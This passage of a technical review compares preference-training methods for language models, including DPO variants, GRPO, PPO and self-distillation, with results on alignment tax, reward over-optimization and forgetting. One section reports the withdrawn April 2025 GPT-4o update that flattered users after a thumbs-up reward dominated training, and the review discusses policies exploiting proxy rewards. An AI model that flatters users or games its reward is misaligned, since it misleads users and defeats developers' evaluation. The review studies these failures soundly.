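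However, removing the downward push on rejected answers altogether would also remove its benefits. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that this push hinders the model's progress early in training but later starts to shape its behavior on unfamiliar data. This may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, also lowers the probability of answers that score below the group's average. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same analysis to GRPO and proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

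### How much ability a model loses

Falling probabilities matter only if the model's answers get worse. A loss of ability caused by preference training is called an "alignment tax". In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) directly measured whether answers got worse for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B.

The training data consisted of 647 synthetic preference pairs about company filings. In 447 of them, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shortened version without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 200, both answers were calls to a software tool, and the rejected one named the wrong tool. The loss combined a length-normalized form of DPO with a "retention term", which rewards the model for keeping the chosen answers likely.

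Yuan tested three tasks with 160 questions each. In the extraction task, the model had to copy three facts from a filing into a fixed format. In the JSON task, it had to produce a correctly structured tool call. In the routing task, it had to reply with one of five labels for the type of request it received.

An ordinary significance test can miss a real loss if the study is too small, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that an ability survived. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that any change is small. The 90% confidence intervals for the change, calculated both across training runs and across questions, had to lie within 5 points of zero. At least seven of the eight runs, each with a different random seed, also had to stay within 5 points. Yuan set these rules after two pilot runs and before the other six.

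| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | 90% interval across questions | Runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

Extraction passed the test, but JSON narrowly failed because one interval extended past −5. Most of the JSON errors were wrong stock tickers in otherwise correct calls.

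Routing collapsed in two ways. Partway through training, the model answered almost 20% of the questions with labels it had made up, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", though this fell to about 11% by the end. The share of answers with a valid but wrong label kept rising, from 15% early in training to 26%. Final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% across runs, so a single run could have given a misleading estimate of the damage.

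The scoring method also affected the results. Halfway through training, measured extraction accuracy had dropped to 62%, mostly because the model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan counted such variants as correct, accuracy was 99%.

The retention term kept the chosen answers about as likely at the end of training as at the start. At least 96% of the growth in the margin between chosen and rejected answers came from suppressing the rejected ones, which ended up roughly a million times less likely per token. Routing still lost 30 points, so keeping the chosen answers likely did not protect an ability that the preference pairs didn't cover.

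But the pairs didn't cover extraction either, and the model could still do it. Yuan suggests that the format of the answers made the difference. Most pairs trained the model to prefer long analyses, which are very different from a bare label. With only three tasks, this is a guess. The extraction questions were also more like the training data, often concerning the same sections of the same companies' filings.

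The drop in the correct answers' probabilities also didn't explain the size of the damage. Per token, these probabilities fell to about 86% of their original level for extraction, 35% for JSON and 23% for routing. The JSON and routing figures are fairly close, but routing lost more than eight times as many points as JSON. The rigid structure of a JSON call may help the model produce it correctly even when the model is less certain.

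The study is limited to one small model, and training changed only 0.034% of its parameters. The responses in its synthetic pairs were also easy to tell apart. Yuan tested no other preference method, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning with a separate reward model would have done less damage. Yuan also didn't train the model without the retention term, which trains it on long analyses and so could have caused part of the loss in routing.

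### What the remedies fix

Most remedies add something to the loss that the difference between two log ratios leaves out. The simplest is a likelihood term, like the retention term above:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x)$$

The weight λ sets how strongly training holds up the chosen answer's probability. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that a likelihood term like this prevented the drop in refusals. Refusal rates rose further when they instead filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

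Another approach is to bound the margin between the two answers. DPO's loss always falls a little as the margin grows. IPO, a related method, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that is lowest at a fixed margin and penalizes larger ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF, which stops widening the margin once it reaches a set size and also adds a likelihood term. A bound limits how hard training suppresses rejected answers, but both answers can still become very unlikely while the margin between them stays the right size. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

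Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each answer a target of its own. Writing $\rho$ for an answer's log ratio, their loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\rho_c-\rho_r)+\Big(\rho_c-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\rho_r+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.1, the targets are +5 for the chosen answer and −5 for the rejected one, so the chosen answer should become about 150 times as likely and the rejected one about 1/150 as likely. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of the chosen answers fell below zero with DPO but stayed positive and kept rising with Cal-DPO.

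Policies A and B from the start of this section show the difference. The losses have different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Loss | Policy A (chosen answer more likely) | Policy B (both answers less likely) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| IPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, λ = 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Cal-DPO | 100 | 1,850 |

DPO and IPO give the two policies the same loss, while the likelihood term and Cal-DPO both give A the lower loss. However, Cal-DPO's targets are crude, because they are the same whether the chosen answer is slightly or far better. They can also be impossible to reach, since an answer that already has a probability of 10% can't become 150 times as likely. The targets also leave out the term log *Z*(*x*) from DPO's derivation, so even an optimal policy generally wouldn't meet them.

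Ren and Sutherland tried to reduce squeezing without a new loss by fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely at the start of DPO, which weakens squeezing. With ChatGPT as the judge, the model won 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, its win rate rose from 47% to 60%. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that weakens the push on the rejected answer during DPO.

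These remedies all act on the answers in the training pairs or on similar ones, so none directly protects an unrelated skill such as Yuan's routing task.

### Over-optimization of a separate reward model

The best-known danger of reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is over-optimization. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimized model gets better at earning the reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer reflects what people want.

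Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many tests, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with both models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

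For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and returns to its starting value at about 55. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance.

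In these experiments, the KL penalty was no better than early stopping at preventing such failures, although in theory it plays an important role. At any given divergence from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

Over-optimization also affects released products. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users about almost anything, and withdrew it three days later. According to OpenAI's own analysis, as Lambert recounts it, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards during reinforcement learning. The new model did well in offline tests, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery.

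More preference data delays over-optimization, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain from *M* comparisons while staying within a KL divergence of *K*. The limit grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Once the divergence from the reference policy, *K*, exceeds log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, increasing it further brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. With ten times as many comparisons, the divergence can usefully increase by only about 2.3. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%.

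To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score they could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers closely followed the predicted curve. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its square-root form. They selected from the reference policy's answers and did not train a policy.

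Their limit applies to any policy that learns only from the comparisons, whether or not it uses a reward model, so it gives no reason to expect that removing the separate reward model would remove the problem. The limit assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, although real models can generalize between similar answers.

### Mixing in pretraining data

Over-optimization concerns the task that the reward is meant to measure. To limit early RLHF's damage to abilities that the reward didn't measure, InstructGPT's developers continued some pretraining during reinforcement learning. In effect, they added a term to the objective:

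$$\text{reward}-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The last term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight. It resembles the likelihood term in direct methods, but it uses a much broader sample of text than the chosen answers.

This remedy does not require a separate reward model. A developer could add the same term to DPO, where it would address the gap left by Yuan's retention term, although Yuan did not test this.

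Neither design necessarily damages a model's other abilities. Lambert quotes a 2023 report in which Qwen's developers found that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. In the later Tülu 3 recipe, the DPO stage improved mathematics and coding as well as chat.

### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

A DPO policy has no separate reward model whose errors it could exploit, but its quality rises and falls in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO or SLiC, each at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy. The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic curve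 in *d* fitted them about as well.

With a weak constraint on divergence, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined. The 1-billion-parameter models over-optimized almost immediately. IPO was the least affected of the three methods and showed little or no decline at the largest size, which supports the case for a bounded margin.

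Length was one suspected cause of the over-optimization, because DPO tends to exaggerate people's preference for longer answers. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not stop the over-optimization.

The paper attributes the problem to answers that nobody compared. Reinforcement learning over-optimizes when the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. In a direct method, the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward, so when it overrates an answer, it also writes that answer more often. The researchers demonstrated this with a small artificial task in which the policy chose among three actions at each step and learned from a single preference pair. With all three methods, both sequences in the pair became less likely during training, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

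Developers also can't detect the decline from the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

A developer also can't detect a separate reward model's failure from its score, which keeps rising. But the developer can train a second reward model as a check. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, then optimized the policy against one and evaluated it with the other. The same check would work for a policy trained with DPO, but it would require training a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

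## Whose answers the model learns from, and what it forgets

If a direct preference method damages a model's other abilities more than RLHF does, the cause could be the lack of a separate reward model or the previously collected answers that the method usually learns from. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 help distinguish these causes. Most train a model on one new task and then retest it on benchmarks for unrelated abilities.

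### Why a model's own answers keep it close to its starting point

Suppose a model answers "Is 7 a prime number?" in one of four ways, two right and two wrong. In an idealized form of on-policy training, the model writes many answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to reproduce the rest exactly. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns from the answers of another model, which always writes "It is prime".

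| Answer | Before training | Trained on its own correct answers | Trained on the other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| "It is prime" | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| "No" | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| "It isn't prime" | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

Both trained models always answer correctly. The model trained on its own answers is still four times as likely to write "Yes" as "It is prime", but training has shifted the other from its usual wording to one it rarely used before.

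In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that discarding a model's wrong answers in this way gives the lowest KL divergence that any fully correct policy can have. They also prove that policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, converge to the closest fully correct policy available. The second proof assumes a simpler family of policies than a neural network's, so it only describes a tendency for language models.

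Learning another model's wording can do harm even when all its answers are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this in a simple classification model with one-token answers. Supervised fine-tuning also taught the model to favor whichever of the equally correct answers the demonstrations used more often, and this shifted the boundary between right and wrong that it had learned on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning did not change the model's preferences among equally correct answers, at least with exact gradients and a symmetrical starting point.

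### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Some runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without a KL penalty. Others used supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, with correct answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured how well the model kept its earlier abilities on six benchmarks: HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense, TruthfulQA for avoiding popular falsehoods, MMLU for general knowledge, IFEval for following instructions, and HumanEval for programming.

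A gentle training run learns less and forgets less, so to compare the methods fairly, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and looked at the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Old abilities barely changed as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of old abilities. Fine-tuned models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started out more capable but faced the same trade-off.

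The researchers needed far more training runs than are practical with language models to find out what determines forgetting, so they built a toy version. They trained a small network to classify pictures of digits and of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many solutions were equally good, just as there are many good ways to write an answer. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing.

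Across about 500 runs per method, the KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), with a single curve for all methods. Measures of how far the weights had moved had an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71. This divergence is an average over the original model's answers, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over the trained policy's answers. In the toy version, KL divergence in the RLHF direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

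Reinforcement learning protected against forgetting only by keeping the network close to its starting point. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning with the correct labels that would move the network least, it forgot less than with reinforcement learning.

The rule is convenient because a developer can apply it without testing the model on old tasks, but later results make it look less dependable. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. In one comparison, the run that diverged less (39 against 48) lost more of its other abilities (34.6 points against 28.9). *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of how far a model's answers had moved. Two training runs moved the model equally far by that measure, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept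 95%.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer a reason for such exceptions. They prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{old}}}$$

where *B* is the range of possible rewards and $D_{\text{old}}$ is the KL divergence on the old task's prompts. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.02 guarantees a change of no more than 0.1. A divergence measured on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar. Luo and colleagues also trained models that handle images and text on a series of reasoning tasks released in 2025, which the models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting there, and GRPO's KL penalty on the new task did not prevent it.

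### Four methods on the same chemistry questions

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain why it forgets less. It trains on answers the model has just generated, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by training the Qwen model on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| Method | Whose answers | Learns from wrong answers? | Forgetting |
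|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own, fresh | Yes | Little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model's own, fresh | No | Little |
| Supervised fine-tuning | GPT-4o's | No | Much |
| SimPO | GPT-4o's correct answers, paired with an outside model's wrong ones | Yes | Much |

In 1–0 Reinforce, the model writes answers and trains only on the correct ones. This is essentially supervised fine-tuning on fresh answers, yet it preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO uses wrong answers in training, as GRPO does, but it caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, also reached the same accuracy on chemistry with a much smaller KL divergence. So the source of the answers mattered, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

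SimPO is the only direct preference method in the table, but putting the reward inside the policy probably isn't why it forgot. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward of any kind and forgot as SimPO did. Without the other two methods, a comparison of SimPO with GRPO would have looked like evidence against putting the reward inside the policy.

None of the four methods used a learned reward model. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce computed rewards by checking the model's answers against the known answers. The lack of a separate reward network can't explain why SimPO forgot more than GRPO, since GRPO had none either. The experiment didn't measure how much GRPO would have forgotten with a learned reward model, whose errors a policy can exploit.

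The test may have put SimPO at a disadvantage. Meng and colleagues had found that a low learning rate and varied training data keep a SimPO policy near its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues used data on one narrow subject and tried no SimPO learning rate below 0.00001, which is high for a direct preference method. They also left the division by length out of the loss. DPO might have done better because, unlike SimPO, it has a reference policy. They did not run the obvious further test, which is to train a direct preference method on the model's own fresh answers.

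### How fresh the answers have to be

Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison in an ICML paper. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They then tested each model on the other tasks, a set of mathematics problems and two safety benchmarks. The supervised answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the reward was again a correctness check.

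In the following table, the first number is the change in accuracy on the new task and the second is the average change on the other tasks, both in points. REINFORCE is older and simpler than GRPO, and it does not compare each answer with the others in its group.

| Model and new task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
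| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Chat ability followed the same pattern. Before training on the arithmetic puzzle, the Llama model won 41.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval. It won none after supervised fine-tuning and 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

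GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, which could have protected the model from forgetting. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except in the Llama models trained on instructions. REINFORCE, which doesn't compare answers within a group as GRPO does, learned much less but forgot similarly little, so that comparison was not the cause either, and the remaining explanation was the use of fresh answers.

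Having the model keep writing fresh answers during training takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues therefore tested how often the answers need replacing, using supervised fine-tuning to train two Qwen models, each on its own correct answers. The models forgot severely when they wrote all the answers before training, but little or not at all when they wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data. With new answers for each pass, they also did at least about as well on the new task as when they trained on the larger model's answers.

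The severe forgetting with answers written beforehand does not fit well with the proof by Shenfeld and colleagues, which implies that training on a model's own correct answers should lead to the closest correct policy, even if the model writes those answers only once. But the proof assumes that the policy learns the whole distribution of correct answers. Chen and colleagues had at most five correct answers per prompt, and repeated training may have fitted the model to those particular answers.

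Training only on the model's newest answers does not always prevent forgetting, though. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual problems during GRPO and found that the model lost some of the solutions it had found earlier in the same run. Mixing its past successful answers back into training preserved more of these solutions.

### The DPO loss on fresh answers

Lanchantin and colleagues trained a direct preference method on the model's own fresh answers. In the chat half of their experiment, the DPO loss did far better with fresh answers than with answers sampled once. The other half used mathematics problems, for which a program checked the final answer and each preference pair consisted of one correct and one wrong solution, both chosen at random. They also tested "semi-online" training, in which the copy of the model that writes the answers is updated only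 every few steps.

The table gives scores for separate models trained on mathematics (MATH500) and on chat (AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard).

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, answers sampled once | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
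| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

With fresh answers, DPO and GRPO performed practically equally in mathematics, and each was ahead on one chat benchmark. Mathematics training didn't require very fresh answers, since it scored 58.9 even when the model generating them was updated only every 100 steps. The same interval made chat training unstable. The advantage of semi-online training is that the model can generate a large batch of answers in parallel while training continues.

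Training on fresh pairs also seems to have avoided likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen answers falls. Lanchantin and colleagues added a likelihood term to keep that probability up, but it didn't help in mathematics because the probability wasn't falling much without it.

These scores measure how well the models learned, and the few results on retention are less encouraging. Online DPO on mathematics raised the MATH500 score to 58.7, but further online DPO on chat reduced it to 33.3, well below the model's starting score. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the score fell from 32.9 to 13.2. Training on chat first and then mathematics resulted in final scores of 54.7 on MATH500 and 62.3 on Arena-Hard.

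So fresh answers did not prevent chat training from harming the model's mathematics. One difference from the experiments with little forgetting is that the chat reward came from a learned reward model, Athene-RM-8B. It tended to favour longer answers, and the policy's answers grew longer during training. The low forgetting that Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues found with correctness checks may therefore not carry over to learned rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues did not run GRPO on the same training sequence, so we don't know whether it would have caused less forgetting than DPO.

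### Online DPO still needs a judge

Ordinary DPO uses data that is already labeled, but online DPO trains on answers the model has just written, so it needs a judge to label them. In the usual version, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reward model does this at every step. This version therefore needs a reward model, as PPO does, but still avoids PPO's value function.

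Kim and colleagues point out that many methods described as online are really iterative, because they collect a whole batch of pairs before each round of training. The judge can be a reward model, another language model, a person or, for problems with known answers, a program. The choice of judge affects the result. Lin and colleagues found that iterative training gained more with a separate reward model as the judge than with the implicit reward.

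A developer who moves to online DPO to get fresh answers therefore usually gives up part of the unified design.

### Learning rate as a rival explanation

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the importance of fresh answers. It studies distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match a larger "teacher" model's probabilities for each token. Distillation makes it possible to change only the source of the answers, which is impossible when comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

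They trained Llama students with 1 billion parameters on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, then tested them on seven unrelated benchmarks. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the average score changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it dropped by 11 to 14 points. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers made little difference at either rate. In a finer series of tests on arithmetic, students that learned from the teacher's answers forgot slightly less than those that learned from their own. With one of the two losses they tried, students learned the new task just as well at the lower rate, so the extra forgetting at the higher rate had no benefit.

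Learning rate can't fully explain the earlier results. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for each method and still found a gap between the methods' best trade-offs. When Chen and colleagues lowered the rate for supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot less but no longer reached the same accuracy on the new task. Distillation may be a milder test because the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token instead of a single answer. The teachers also came from the same family of models as their students, so their answers were probably more like the students' own than GPT-4o's answers are like a Qwen model's.

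The learning rate also makes one of the better results for DPO harder to interpret. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had two multilingual models write 64 answers to each prompt before training and scored the answers with a separate reward model. They then either fine-tuned each model on its highest-scoring answers or ran DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring ones. For the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning lowered benchmark scores by 3.0 to 10.6 points, depending on the language, while DPO kept them within 0.6 points of the starting score in all seven languages.

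Both methods used the model's own answers without refreshing them, so the source of the answers doesn't explain this difference. The DPO loss may have protected the model, but fine-tuning also used a learning rate 40 times as high, which could account for much of the damage. Refreshing the answers during DPO brought no further improvement, unlike in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, and using other models' answers reduced the gains.

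*Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models to new uses, describes how plain supervised fine-tuning quickly damaged general abilities, even with broad data that included general-purpose examples. The developers chose DPO on preference pairs collected beforehand, and they describe it as much more robust to forgetting. This is hard to reconcile with the SimPO result. DPO's reference policy or a lower learning rate could explain the difference, but nobody has tested either explanation directly.

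### Fresh answers without a separate reward model

Self-distillation combines a unified reward with fresh answers. In the method of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the prompt *x*, while the teacher also sees a demonstration *c* of a good answer. The student writes an answer *y*, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. In theory, this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

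$$r(x,y,c)=\log\frac{\pi(y|x,c)}{\pi(y|x)}$$

Like DPO's implicit reward, this is a log ratio, but both probabilities come from the same model, one with the demonstration and one without. The method needs demonstrations but no reward model or preference labels.

On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the problems without help and all of them when given a demonstration. The model given demonstrations, which served as the teacher, also stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Self-distillation taught the model new skills without significant loss on the six benchmarks from *RL's Razor*, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial losses. A single model also learned three skills in a row and kept all of them. Self-distillation took about four times as long to train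 as supervised fine-tuning.

A related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), shows the teacher feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and tested it on other tasks.

| Training | Programming | Average on other tasks |
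|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SDPO learned the most and lost the least, but the losses were all small and differed by only a point.

A longer test in *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reversed the ranking. Models were trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. After the first stage, SDPO led GRPO in mathematics by 56.4% to 44.7%. By the end, SDPO's mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, and it scored 9.9% in tool use. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. A version of SDPO whose teacher followed the student's changes more quickly collapsed almost to zero during the third stage.

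Both methods used fresh answers, so the collapse must have another cause. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a loop in which the student copies the teacher's quirks, the teacher then picks them up from the student, and each round strengthens them. A separate correctness check cannot drift in this way. Such a loop is a risk of letting a policy supply its own training signal, but DPO is less exposed to it because its labels come from outside and its reference policy is usually frozen. SDPO also corrects every token, whereas GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, and that difference alone could make SDPO drift more.

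### Whether unification itself costs capability

There is little evidence that a model forgets more because its reward is inside the policy. In the four-way comparison, where no method had a learned reward model, forgetting depended on whose answers the model trained on. With fresh answers, models learned new tasks about as well with the DPO loss as with GRPO, and one self-distillation method with no separate reward model preserved old abilities well.

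A small loss of unrelated abilities is still possible, because none of these experiments tested for it directly. A proper test would train one copy of a model with DPO and another with GRPO, each at a well-chosen learning rate, and then measure unrelated abilities. Both copies would train on fresh answers to the same prompts, judged by the same learned reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues came closest, but they measured how chat training affected mathematics only for DPO.

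The unified design can still lead to more forgetting indirectly. DPO is appealing largely because it can train on a fixed set of old answers without a judge, but forgetting is harder to avoid with this kind of training. Developers who train this way have the most reason to use a low learning rate and to test unrelated abilities throughout training.

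## General capability in direct comparisons

Nobody has yet run that test in full, but several groups have trained the same starting model with both a direct preference method and reinforcement learning. Most of them tested the model mainly on the task they had trained it for, so their results are better evidence of how much each method improves performance on that task than of how much general capability the model loses.

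### Two comparisons from 2024

In early 2024, DPO models did well on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. Xu and colleagues tested whether better settings would improve PPO's results on those benchmarks. They found that it helped to use larger batches, rescale the estimate of how much better than expected an answer was, and update the reference policy slowly to follow the model being trained.

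PPO's performance depended heavily on its settings. On introductory problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises with test cases, a fine-tuned Code Llama model with 34 billion parameters solved 38.6% within five attempts. Basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%, while PPO with all three changes raised it to 44.4%. A researcher who compared DPO with badly tuned PPO could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

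The next table compares the methods on dialogue and safety using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and on programming using the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. The labels for iterative DPO came from test cases for programming and from a reward model for the other tasks. CodeContests is a harder set of programming problems.

| Test | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
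| Dialogue, score from an outside reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In dialogue, PPO and DPO differed in where the reward was stored, whose answers the model learned from, and the loss. Iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between them while keeping the DPO loss, so much of PPO's lead probably came from the new answers and their labels. On safety, both forms of DPO made the model safer but slightly less helpful, while PPO improved both safety and helpfulness.

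PPO's lead was clearest in programming, but those runs used test cases instead of a learned reward model to supply PPO's rewards and iterative DPO's labels. The results therefore don't show whether a separate reward model helps. The methods also trained on different programs. On CodeContests, ordinary DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, while PPO learned from the model's own programs. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. On APPS, iterative DPO used the model's own programs but substituted a solution from the dataset whenever the model had not found one.

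In later mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO on fresh answers matched GRPO, which suggests that the DPO loss alone doesn't explain these failures. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, slightly fewer than the fine-tuned model's 30.0%. All of these tests resembled the training tasks, so they provide no evidence about forgetting.

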